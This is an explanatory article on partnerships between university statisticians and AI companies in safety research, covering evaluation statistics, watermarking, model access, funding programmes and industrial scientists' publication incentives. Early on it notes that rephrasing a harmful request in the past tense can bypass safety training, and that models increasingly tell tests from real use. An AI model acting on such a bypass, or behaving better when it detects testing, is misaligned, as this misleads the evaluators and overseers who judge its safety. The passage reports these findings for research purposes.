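# How universities and AI companies work together on AI safety research: statisticians, industrial research scientists and the publication of proprietary work

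## Why statisticians and AI companies work together on safety

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, try to explain what goes on inside them and monitor systems already in use. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. University statisticians also take part, sometimes in joint projects with industrial research scientists, who do research for a company and may publish some of it.

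Most of the models concerned are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment and write an answer one prediction at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, as Ji, Yuan and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). The software then usually picks at random among the likelier entries, so the same question can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next. Many safety questions are therefore about how often something happens.

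### Counting dangerous answers, detecting machine-written text

A company that wants to know how often its model gives dangerous help might send it 1,000 requests for instructions on making a poison and count the usable answers. This kind of test, a set of inputs with a scoring rule, is called an evaluation. Even if the count is zero, the true rate may be above zero. A standard approximation then puts the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval at three divided by the number of trials, here 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the model could still give about 3,000 dangerous answers to a million such requests.

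That arithmetic assumes the 1,000 requests are a random sample of those the model will receive in use, which they almost never are. People who want to misuse a model look for wordings that the testers did not think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that merely putting a harmful request into the past tense can get round a model's safety training. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. When a model can do this, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The report concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

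The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed the sampling problem in a technical publication in February 2026. NIST's accompanying summary, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample from it. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test without enough evidence that they differ on the wider population. NIST worked with tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the distinction matters at least as much for dangerous requests, because the 1,000 test prompts are meant to show how a model would respond to other such requests.

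An AI company can help teachers tell whether a machine wrote an essay by adding a watermark, which in text usually means a slight, hidden bias in the choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses words from that half more often. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word text will contain about 100 of them, give or take about seven. A person would reach 130 by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand such texts.

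The teacher has carried out a hypothesis test, which can wrongly flag human writing or miss machine writing. The acceptable balance between these errors depends on the setting. A detector that wrongly flags one per cent of human texts will flag the work of ten honest students in every thousand. Paraphrasing weakens the signal, and short texts contain little of it. Detectors that work without a watermark do worse still; Bengio and colleagues describe their success rate as limited.

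### What each side has and lacks

AI companies have the models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, academia one, and the two together five. The research organisation Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the counts describe prominent models and not the whole field. Cost explains much of the imbalance. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which rules out independent replication. The companies also know what went into the training data, which safety problems arose during development and how unreleased versions behaved, and they hold the records of what users ask.

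AI companies lack some of the statistical methods needed to evaluate their models. NIST says that evaluators often leave their assumptions unstated, confuse different notions of performance and misjudge uncertainty. Companies also lack some credibility when they report on the safety of their own products, because they have a stake in the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators can expose a company's blind spots and make its safety claims easier to trust. The argument is plausible, but all five authors work outside the companies, and they make a case for access without measuring how much outside evaluation helps.

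Statisticians have spent a century on sampling, the design of experiments and the measurement of uncertainty. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a town hall discussion from the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings in which senior statisticians considered what their profession could offer. Bhramar Mukherjee of Yale listed bias in training data, sampling strategies and the rigorous comparison of models. She also advised her colleagues to accept that they were unlikely to build better language models themselves, and to form partnerships with industry and national laboratories. Abel Rodriguez of the University of California, Santa Cruz, pointed to basic gaps in training that get in the way of such partnerships: many statisticians never learn version control, software engineering or how to fetch data through a programming interface.

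The panel disagreed about how far the traditional strengths carry over. Xihong Lin of Harvard asked what the "population" is when a model has learned from text gathered across the internet, a hard question for statisticians, who use samples to draw inferences about populations. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went further, warning that terms such as "uncertainty quantification" and "bounds" can give an illusion of understanding and stop researchers from looking at how models work on real problems. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, agreed with nearly everything Xing said.

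The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) argues more confidently that statisticians are needed. The society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, calls current evaluation of language models fragmented and inadequate, and asks the government to invest in joint work with industry and academia. The society has a professional interest in that conclusion. NIST's worked examples support it better because they show specific calculations that common practice gets wrong.

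### Kinds of access

How much a university statistician can do without a company's cooperation depends on their access to its models. With API access, a researcher sends inputs to a model over the internet and receives outputs, but never sees the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Companies cap the number of requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the caps on a public product may leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically significant result. Deep access means access to anything beyond the public product, such as the probabilities behind each word, versions without safety filters, training data or internal tools. It is riskier for the company because outsiders can sometimes use the word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Open-weight models have weights that anyone may download, run and alter. In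 early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best of them were less than a year behind the best closed models. They also stress that a company cannot recall released weights, and that downloaded weights often come without the training data.

A statistician can invent a watermark, apply it to an open-weight model and measure its error rates without asking anybody. But measuring how often a commercial chatbot gives real users dangerous help requires their conversations, which only the company has.

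### From Bell Labs to closed models

Statisticians worked in industrial laboratories long before language models existed. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart, a graph of measurements over time with limits that help an engineer tell ordinary variation from a real change in the process. He worked in the inspection department of Western Electric, which made equipment for the American telephone system. According to *Some Comments on the History of Statistics in New Jersey* (1989), the department moved into the newly formed Bell Laboratories in 1925. Amstat News' *Walter A. Shewhart, 1891–1967* describes his view of quality control as a continuous cycle in which results from consumers fed back into product design. A company that monitors a released model and retrains it on what it finds does something similar.

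The statistician John Tukey joined Bell Labs in 1945 and stayed for 40 years while also working at Princeton. Mallows (2003), in *John Tukey at Bell Labs*, recalls that Tukey taught and supervised research students at Princeton, while at Bell he worked on joint projects and commented on his colleagues' problems. The laboratory's staff tried out his new techniques for exploring data and told him which ones worked. He also worked with engineers there to develop methods for estimating how a signal's energy spreads across frequencies. The company's own journal published the papers on these methods in 1958, and a commercial publisher reprinted them the next year. Mallows remarks that an academic statistician would find the papers difficult, though much in them would be clear to a communications engineer.

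Tukey's career is good evidence that a company's problems can produce public methods. It is weaker evidence about what Bell Labs did not publish, because Mallows wrote about Tukey with affection, as a colleague whom Tukey had recruited. The training company Statistics.com also notes in *Historical Spotlight Bell Labs and Statistics* that the laboratory's owners needed a profit, which pulled research towards commercial products.

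Corporate machine-learning laboratories published a great deal in the 2010s. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-2 model in 2019 but did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025. The field became less open in the years between. By Stanford HAI's count, about half of notable models in 2020 had open training code. By 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models had withheld the training code, and four models had fully open code. API access had become the most common form of release, with 45 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems.

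These figures track code and technical details, and a company can withhold both while still publishing findings on safety, though outsiders then have a harder time checking them. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about training data, such as intellectual property, competition and security, but add that doing so can also hide the use of unlicensed material.

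### Access or the freedom to publish

*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) gives the clearest account of the resulting difficulty, in the case of social scientists who wanted data from Facebook. In the traditional partnership, a firm gave a university laboratory money, data or the time of a few employees. In return it often received the first chance to license any patents and the right to prepublication review, which allows a company to read a paper before it appears and comment or ask for a delay, but not to forbid publication. Prepublication approval is a much stronger right, because the paper cannot appear unless the company agrees.

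King and Persily think that this arrangement often fails for large collections of data about human behaviour. These data have become more informative, which raises their scientific value but also the risk that sharing them will violate people's privacy or help a competitor. Firms are therefore unwilling to give any one researcher both complete access and the freedom to publish without approval. Employees and consultants sign nondisclosure agreements, see the data they need and must get approval before they publish. Outside academics can publish without approval, but they cannot obtain the data.

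Statisticians need more from a company than a file of data. According to King and Persily, sound inference needs the whole chain of evidence from the world to the data, and parts of that chain are proprietary. For a statistician estimating the rate of dangerous help, the chain would include which version of the model answered, which filters were running, how the company sampled conversations and who decided that an answer counted as dangerous. A mistake about any of these can distort the estimate more than the sampling error reflected in a confidence interval.

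Prepublication approval also creates selection bias. If ten teams measure a model's failures and the company allows only the five most reassuring papers to be published, a reader who averages their results will be misled even if every published number is correct. King and Persily observe that the restriction is more limiting the closer a research question is to the firm's products. Safety researchers very often study the products themselves.

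King and Persily put the dilemma starkly, though it has exceptions. They mention productive ad hoc compromises, such as a study of Uber drivers, but call them rare. Open-weight models also ease the dilemma for questions about how models work in general. King and Persily's remedy was to split the two roles between different groups of academics, which they tried with Facebook through Social Science One, an organisation they founded.

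There is little direct evidence on how statisticians fare in such arrangements. The town hall recorded opinions, and the Royal Statistical Society made recommendations. Ji and colleagues, who include university statisticians and scientists at Meta, wrote a survey together. Other joint work includes a study on forecasting failures too rare for an ordinary test to catch, but published work is not a measure of how many partnerships broke down or never started. Much of the evidence on access, funding and publication therefore comes from neighbouring disciplines, and should be labelled as such when it is used to draw conclusions about statisticians. Some of it will apply poorly, because a social scientist who studies Facebook needs records of real people, whereas a statistician can put new questions to a language model without using anyone's private data. King and Persily's experience is therefore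 more relevant to research on user conversations than to research on the model itself.

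## How people, money and time are shared

A statistician can work with an AI company as an unpaid co-author or spend half the week on its staff. This choice largely determines whether they get access or the freedom to publish, the dilemma King and Persily describe. Company funding for a university usually leaves the researcher free to publish but rarely includes access to the internals of the company's models.

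The best recent survey of these arrangements, *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (Hall, Jain and Sarkar, 2025), reports on a workshop held by the industry committee of the Computing Research Association, an American body. The 32 participants included people from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. They described common problems but did not count them, so their account cannot show how often any arrangement fails.

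### Co-authorship and consulting

Informal co-authorship needs no contract between the employers. A professor and a company scientist agree on a question, and each employer keeps paying its own employee. They usually choose something they can study with public models, because the professor has no right to see anything else. The company scientist must still follow the employer's rules on publication, and so may need an approval that the professor does not. An author list, such as that of the survey by Ji and colleagues, doesn't show who paid for the work or on what terms. Informal projects can easily end unfinished when the company scientist moves to another team, since nobody has promised to complete them. Hall and colleagues also describe a more general mismatch between companies' near-term goals and academics' longer horizons.

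A professor who consults for a company keeps the university job and is paid to advise on a problem the company has chosen. A statistician who checks the sampling design of an evaluation, for example, may see an unreleased model and confidential results, but will usually need the company's approval to publish, as an employee would. The statistician may improve the evaluation a good deal and never be able to write about it. This arrangement is reasonable for someone who wants to make a product safer, but it adds little to public knowledge.

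### Professors with two employers

A professor with a part-time company post might spend one day a week on the company's payroll as a member of a research team. Unlike a consultant with a single task, they can follow a problem for months and use the team's internal tools. The company chooses what the professor works on that day and can refuse to approve a paper.

In a dual appointment, the university and the company formally divide the professor's time, sometimes for years. Tukey split his career this way between Princeton and Bell Labs. The Computing Community Consortium's *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* reports that extended joint appointments later became much more common in artificial intelligence, and that companies wanted the graduate students as well as the professors.

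When a professor works for both a university and a company, UIDP, an organisation that promotes partnerships between the two, advises them to set clear rules about when and where the professor does each job. Such rules are hard to apply to ideas. For example, on a company day a statistician might think of a better way to estimate rare failures, then test it on an open-weight model on a university day. The university and the company may then disagree about whether a paper on the method needs the company's approval.

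The university also loses some teaching and supervision. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington defends the arrangement in UIDP's account, saying, "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero." His argument holds if the professor would otherwise have left altogether, but is weaker if the professor would have stayed full-time. Hall and colleagues cite an earlier association report which found that flexible, longer-term dual appointments can help universities keep their staff, but better retention is little evidence of how students are affected.

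Some academics work at a company full-time for a limited period. A professor may spend a sabbatical there, and a newly hired professor may work there for a year before starting at the university. During that time, they are in much the same position as any other company researcher.

### Students and visiting company scientists

A doctoral student on a placement becomes a temporary employee. The company pays, a company mentor usually sets the problem, and the student may get access that no professor could get from outside. The placement can put the thesis at risk, because the company may not let a student who spends three months testing an unreleased model publish the results, and those months still count against the time available for the degree.

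Some companies instead pay for the last year or two of a doctorate, which Hall and colleagues call mutually beneficial. The student stays at the university and already has a topic, so the company can look for someone whose work suits its needs. This protects the thesis better than a placement does, but the student depends on one company's budget when changing topic would be hardest.

Company scientists can also join a university research group for a few weeks or months, usually on their company salary. They know which problems matter in practice, and the hosts contribute students and methods. However, the hosts gain no right to use the company's models, and the visitor may be unable to explain a problem properly without revealing confidential information.

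### Research contracts and gifts

Under a sponsored research contract, the company pays the university, which employs the professor and any students. The parties agree on the question, the budget and the expected results before work starts. The contract can also grant access to particular data or models, which makes it one of the few ways a university team can see proprietary material without joining the company. In the traditional version that King and Persily describe, the company could review the work before publication but had no right to approve it.

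Universities and companies usually have difficulty negotiating agreements. Hall and colleagues list intellectual property and administrative friction among the main obstacles. They recommend master agreements, in which a company and a university settle the standard terms once, so that later projects need little more than a description of the work. Delays matter in AI because a company may replace a model before the two legal departments agree on how to study it.

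An unrestricted gift avoids most of that negotiation. The company funds a professor's research without asking for a particular result. The professor picks the question and the company can't block a paper, but the gift brings no access. The company can also decline to give again, which is a serious problem for a professor who has used the money to hire a student for several years.

### Buying membership: the Stanford Center for AI Safety

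A university centre can collect annual fees from many companies instead of negotiating a contract with each. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* has three levels:

| Level | Yearly fee | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to events, display of its logo and a discount on some executive courses |
| Associate | $150,000 | The above, plus access to recruiting, a yearly meeting with faculty and engagement with one research theme |
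| Strategic | $300,000 | The above, plus twice-yearly faculty meetings, a second research theme, contact with several research groups and named support for research or a scholar |

Companies at the upper two levels can send a visiting scholar for an additional $75,000, which brings the annual total to $225,000 for an Associate and $375,000 for a Strategic member. Moving from Associate to Strategic costs another $150,000 a year and gives the company closer contact with the faculty and "engagement" with a second theme. The centre does not define "engagement" further, so it could mean anything from regular conversations to influence over the research plan.

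Companies cannot buy exclusive results, because the centre releases all its research and software openly, including the results of member-funded work. A company that pays $375,000 gets the same papers as the public. Members pay for early conversations, introductions to students and association with the centre's name.

The open-release rule protects publication well, but it gives a company little reason to bring its most sensitive problems to Stanford. The listed benefits also do not give the university access to members' models or data. A statistician at the centre could use membership money to develop a general method for measuring failure rates, but would probably need a separate agreement to try it on a company's private records.

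### A public body in between: the Alignment Project

Pooled funds put more distance between the company and the researcher. A large recent example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It funds alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, new backers including OpenAI and Microsoft helped bring the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

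OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and almost half of the new money. The total works out at about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, though individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. At most 7.5 per cent of applicants received money.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the rules for the first round. Researchers proposed their own questions within the institute's list of priorities. A member of the institute's staff, called a research sponsor, then helped each shortlisted team improve its plan over about three weeks. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that assessed the final applications, because the institute did not want people to judge proposals they had helped to write. A selection board made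 the funding decisions.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that the fund could support. That is plausible, because OpenAI announced its grant after the expert reviews. But the fund's money is not fully pooled. The UK AI Security Institute warned applicants that certain funders might add their own scoring, and it described funding agreements as being between the host institution and "the funder(s)". Canada's contribution, which the Canadian research organisation CIFAR put at up to $1 million, was for Canadian research only. How well the institute separates donors from researchers therefore depends partly on which funder signs the agreement.

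When asked whether papers would need approval, the institute said any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and told researchers to check before releasing results. It expected ordinary grant rules to apply in most cases, but said there could be extra conditions where venture capital was involved. Companies that applied could receive investment in exchange for shares, while universities and non-profits received grants. Recipients own what they create, subject to a licence for the Alignment Project.

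Several of the successful projects are statistical. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, describes two, each with $165,000 for one year and an option for a second year. Bei Jiang is adapting methods that other fields use for rare events to measure failures that ordinary tests miss. Linglong Kong is testing a statistical way to correct a model's behaviour by continuing to train it while it is in use. At Stanford, the statistician John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

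The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that one of these grants will support five full-time researchers for two years. They are studying whether models can detect that they are being tested. The fund can also provide computing power and API credits, including up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. It does not promise deep access to the contributing companies' models. OpenAI says that research that depends on frontier models is often difficult for outsiders, and presents the grant as support for independent and more conceptual work.

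The fund's practical terms suit an established university better than a small group. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so if a team spends £450,000 evenly over 18 months, its host must cover £25,000 each month until the fund repays it. The money can support a doctoral student during a project but not through a full four-year degree. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

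The lack of continuity in funding is a bigger weakness. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants in the summer of 2026. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute says it has since closed applications and considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A statistician who hired a student in the hope of a second grant would now have to find other funding.

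The AI Safety Fund uses a similar model on a smaller scale. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund asked for proposals on specific subjects, such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Its recipients include the California Institute of Technology and organisations outside universities.

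### Company credits and fellowships

Companies also run programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for work on subjects such as alignment, misuse and robustness. The credits last 12 months and work only with publicly available models. Applicants propose their own questions, and OpenAI reviews applications four times a year. Someone who applies just after the December review could wait until April for the credits. Researchers who change university cannot take their credits with them, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

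How precisely a statistician can estimate a failure rate with $1,000 in credits depends on the cost of each test. If a short answer costs one cent, the credits buy 100,000 answers. If none of them is dangerous, the upper limit on the true rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials, or 0.003 per cent. A test in which the model carries out a long task might cost $5 a run. The same credits then buy 200 runs, and the upper limit is 1.5 per cent even if no run fails. The programme is useful for studying short answers but much too small for a precise study of rare failures in long tasks.

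Recipients must also follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies. A safety researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests may look like a customer who wants harmful answers, and the company tells researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. In December 2024, OpenAI separately offered safety researchers access to models before release. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted use of the models to safety research and allowed the company to review researchers' prompts and withdraw access.

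Fellowships pay for people's time as well as their computing. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot Safety Fellowship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. Fellows can work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They receive API credits but no access to internal systems. Less than five months is enough to build a new test, but leaves a statistician little time to collect data again if the first sampling turns out to be wrong.

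Anthropic's fellows programme likewise provides money, mentors and computing power to independent researchers, who usually make their work public, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Regular contact with a mentor may help a newcomer more than the stipend, because a mentor knows which questions the company's own researchers have already tried. This contact also gives the company informal influence over which questions fellows choose.

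Much of what AI companies offer academics has little to do with safety. Meta is giving five American universities a total of $2 million to use its models in medicine, science and mathematics. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to its models, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme will start with 10,000 users and is part of a $250 million initiative for science.

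OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project is three per cent of that sum. The comparison is rough because providing product access costs a company less than the list price, while a grant costs its full value. But a university that counts every partnership with an AI company as support for safety research will greatly overstate how much support there is.

### The arrangements compared

The table gives the usual case for each arrangement, but a particular contract can change almost any entry. The last four rows follow the terms of the programmes described above.

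| Arrangement | Who pays | Who employs the researcher | Who picks the question | Access to company systems | Who may stop publication | Common or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal co-authorship | Each employer pays its own person | University and company separately | The authors | Usually public models only | The company, through its own scientist | The company scientist moves to other work |
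| Consulting | Company | University; the company hires the professor as a contractor | Company | Whatever the task requires | Company | The findings stay secret |
| Part-time company post | Both, for their own days | Both | Company, on company days | Similar to other team members | Company, for company work | The two jobs overlap |
| Dual appointment | Both, in agreed shares | Both, or one on behalf of both | Each employer, for its share | Staff access for company work | Company, for company work | Students and teaching lose time |
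| Doctoral student in a company | Company | Company, temporarily | Company mentor | Staff access for the project | Company | The student cannot use the results in a thesis |
| Company scientist at a university | Company | Company | Visitor and hosts | None for the hosts without a further agreement | Company, for confidential material | The visitor cannot share the details |
| Sponsored research contract | Company | University | Both, in advance | What the contract lists | Traditionally nobody, though the company may ask for a delay | Negotiation takes too long |
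| Unrestricted gift | Company | University | Professor | None | Nobody | The company does not give again |
| Membership of a centre (Stanford) | Member companies | University | The centre, with some engagement from members | None listed | No member; the centre releases its work openly | Companies keep sensitive problems to themselves |
| Pooled fund (Alignment Project) | Governments, companies and charities | Host institution | Researcher, within the fund's priorities | Computing power and API credits | Depends on the funder | No further round follows |
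| Company credits (OpenAI) | Company | University or research organisation | Researcher, within the company's areas of interest | Public models | Depends on OpenAI's publication policy | The credits run out or the company suspends the account |
| Company fellowship (OpenAI) | Company | Depends on the fellowship agreement | Fellow, with a company mentor | API credits but no internal systems | Depends on the fellowship agreement | The project needs more time |

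## What industrial research scientists do in joint work

A university statistician who works with an AI company usually deals with one person there, a research scientist. This scientist shares the research as a co-author and also does a good deal of work that rarely appears in the paper.

In a hypothetical example, a statistician wants to know how often a company's chatbot gives real users dangerous help, and a scientist at the company agrees to study this with her.

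### From the question to the product

The statistician and the company scientist need a question that matters to both. According to King and Persily, the best questions interest other academics and either help the company make decisions or have no bearing on its interests. They add that few companies will support research that only judges their conduct and gives them no chance to improve the product. Whether last month's filter worked would interest the company but hardly anyone else, while both sides would want to know how to estimate the rate of dangerous answers when reviewers read only a few conversations. The company scientist knows which internal problems remain unsolved, and so can keep the statistician from spending a year on one the company has already solved.

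The pair also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. A student told them the really hard part is defining a bad output, which the student's own work had taken as given. If the pair simply adopt the company's existing labels, their estimate may be precise but measure the wrong thing.

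The scientist then has to win support inside the company. Reviewing 100,000 conversations at two minutes each takes more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. A manager has to approve that time, and the team that holds the conversations has to let the scientist use them. The scientist will have a stronger case if a product team already wants the answer. Without a manager's support, the scientist must do the work in spare time, and will probably drop it when the next model release approaches.

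The statistician is not allowed to read users' conversations, so the scientist restates the problem without them. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of every million conversations, and reviewers find dangerous help in 200 of those. The reviewers also read 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the 999,000 that the filter passed, and find none. That result is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 missed conversations, so the 200 known cases could be nearly all of the total or only a sixteenth of it.

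The scientist can restate this problem for the statistician with made-up figures and without anyone's private conversations. The statistician can then work out how reviewers should divide their time between flagged and unflagged conversations. If the scientist doesn't restate the problem, the company's lawyers will probably refuse to share anything. But a careless restatement can leave out what made the problem hard, such as a filter whose rules change every week.

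Next, the statistician writes the analysis and tries it on artificial records. The scientist runs it on the real ones and sends back totals. Errors are hard to find because the person who knows the code best cannot see the data. If some conversations appear twice in the records, only the scientist is likely to notice. If the company takes a week to check each set of results before releasing it, ten attempts take ten weeks. The scientist might run several versions of the analysis and pass on only the most flattering results, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The pair can reduce that risk by writing down the analysis before the first run. If nobody at the company runs the code, the pair will never find out whether the method works on real conversations.

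The scientist must also explain the data. King and Persily point out that a company's data scientists typically know a lot that isn't formally documented. In the invented project, the recorded rate of dangerous answers might halve in March. The statistician could reasonably conclude that a new model is safer, while the scientist knows that reviewers received new instructions that month. She depends heavily on his goodwill to tell her, because she may not know what to ask.

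When the team has a draft, the industrial scientist takes it through the company's internal clearance. The scientist knows the paper and can find out what worries the company's reviewers, so removing one number may be enough to keep the result in the paper. Without the scientist, the draft may wait for months, or a reviewer who does not follow the argument may cut the table that supports it.

Before a published method can change the chatbot, engineers have to rewrite the research code so that it runs every day, and someone has to take responsibility for acting when the rate rises. The method must also be quick to repeat, because companies update their models often. An industry researcher told Bo and colleagues that studies with human participants cannot always keep up.

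If nobody takes on this last task, the statistician still gets a publication, but the chatbot does not change for its users. Research scientists at the company may not have the contacts needed to do it. *Young Scientists and Their Work*, a doctoral thesis (Merrick, 1975), describes a study of some 400 scientists and engineers by Norman Ellis, who found that industrial researchers often had little contact with the operations of the rest of the firm.

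### Loyalty to science and to the company

Sociologists long expected scientists to be unhappy in companies. From the late 1930s, Robert Merton argued that scientists absorb the moral rules of their profession, including that findings belong to the whole scientific community and that scientists should not do research for personal wealth or popularity. Kornhauser's *Scientists in industry* (1962) examined what happens when people with these values join a company. In Merrick's summary, managers need to coordinate research with the rest of the business, while scientists want to choose their problems and follow new leads. Secrecy also denies scientists the recognition they would earn from publishing. Kornhauser accepted that some scientists tolerate secrecy and that some companies have liberal publication policies, but he thought some conflict was unavoidable.

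Researchers who looked for this conflict often found little of it. *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1965) describes one industrial laboratory where only two of seven expected sources of strain between scientists and managers were evident. It attributes this partly to the two groups' similar attitudes and backgrounds.

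Merrick surveyed 357 British physics and chemistry students at the end of their doctorates, then interviewed 40 of them after about a year in industrial jobs. Those 40 accepted commercial aims and were eager to be useful. The future academics in her survey were no more attached to the ideals of pure science than those going into industry, so industry had not simply attracted the students who cared least about them. However, few of the scientists she interviewed are likely to have had an important finding suppressed in their first year.

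Barry Barnes, whose work Merrick also describes, interviewed 55 science graduates before and after they took industrial jobs. Once at work, almost none worried about publishing, even those who had stressed its importance at university. They also didn't mind the company choosing their projects, but they resented orders from people who ignored their technical knowledge, and some clashed with their superiors over this. A company scientist with these attitudes would object more strongly to a misleading safety estimate than to the cancellation of a paper.

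### How much scientists will give up to publish

Economists have studied the same question by looking at pay. If scientists value publication, a company that allows it should be able to hire them for less. Average salaries can hide this effect because abler scientists are offered both higher pay and more freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, therefore compared the different job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in the study received.

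In an invented example, a strong candidate has two offers of $120,000 from companies that allow publication and one of $130,000 from a company that forbids it. A weaker candidate has one offer of $80,000 with publication and two of $90,000 without. The average offer is about $106,700 with publication and $103,300 without, so publication appears to raise pay. Yet either candidate could earn $10,000 more by accepting a job that forbids publication.

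Stern found that jobs offering the biologists more freedom to do science paid less, even when he left out academic posts, but the result depended on comparing offers made to the same person. One strength of his evidence is that employers had actually made these offers. However, it comes from one field and describes an average.

Scientists differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), they later studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would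 hardly do so for any salary. People may misjudge what they would accept in a real negotiation, but the surveys capture the preferences of scientists who would never take a secretive job, and data on accepted salaries cannot.

A company can therefore keep its research secret cheaply if it hires people who do not mind giving up publishing, but they may be less able researchers. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at leading institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They cost more to hire even when they could publish.

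A scientist's reasons for publishing matter to a university partner too. Sauermann and Roach suggest that a scientist who wants to contribute to knowledge may accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, while one who wants to impress future employers may later demand a raise or leave. If the scientist leaves, the university could lose its partner inside the company soon after their first successful paper.

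### What the company gets from research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assume that companies do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A company needs its own researchers to make use of what other organisations discover. When more knowledge flows between companies, those researchers have more to learn from, and it may be worth employing more of them. By contrast, economists had traditionally expected companies to spend less on research when competitors could easily benefit from the results.

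*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by the same economists, gives this ability its usual name. A company has absorptive capacity if it can recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, all of which takes prior knowledge. If nobody at an AI company understands the statistics of rare events, nobody there can tell whether a professor's new method would improve its safety tests. Company scientists are valuable in joint projects partly because they can judge and adapt the statisticians' work.

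This theory better explains why a company would hire such a scientist than why it would let him publish, since the company could learn from universities without publishing anything itself. Sauermann and Roach point to other motives. Companies will struggle to recruit the best scientists without offering publication, and earlier research suggests that publishing can make a company's own research more productive. Some companies reward employees for writing papers. A company may therefore want publication more than some of its scientists do, the reverse of the conflict that Kornhauser described.

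### How AI laboratories differ

Much of this evidence comes from biologists, physicists and chemists, and some of it is more than 50 years old. AI companies face different risks when they publish. A drug company can patent a molecule and then publish what it has learned, but an AI company often relies on keeping its training methods secret. A paper about those methods could help competitors at once.

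Safety research is a partial exception. A company loses little if a competitor copies its test for dangerous answers, and might benefit if the test prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry. But it could lose customers if a paper shows how often its own model fails. These incentives should make companies more willing to share methods than results about their products, so a scientist who wants to publish both will need much more internal support for the results.

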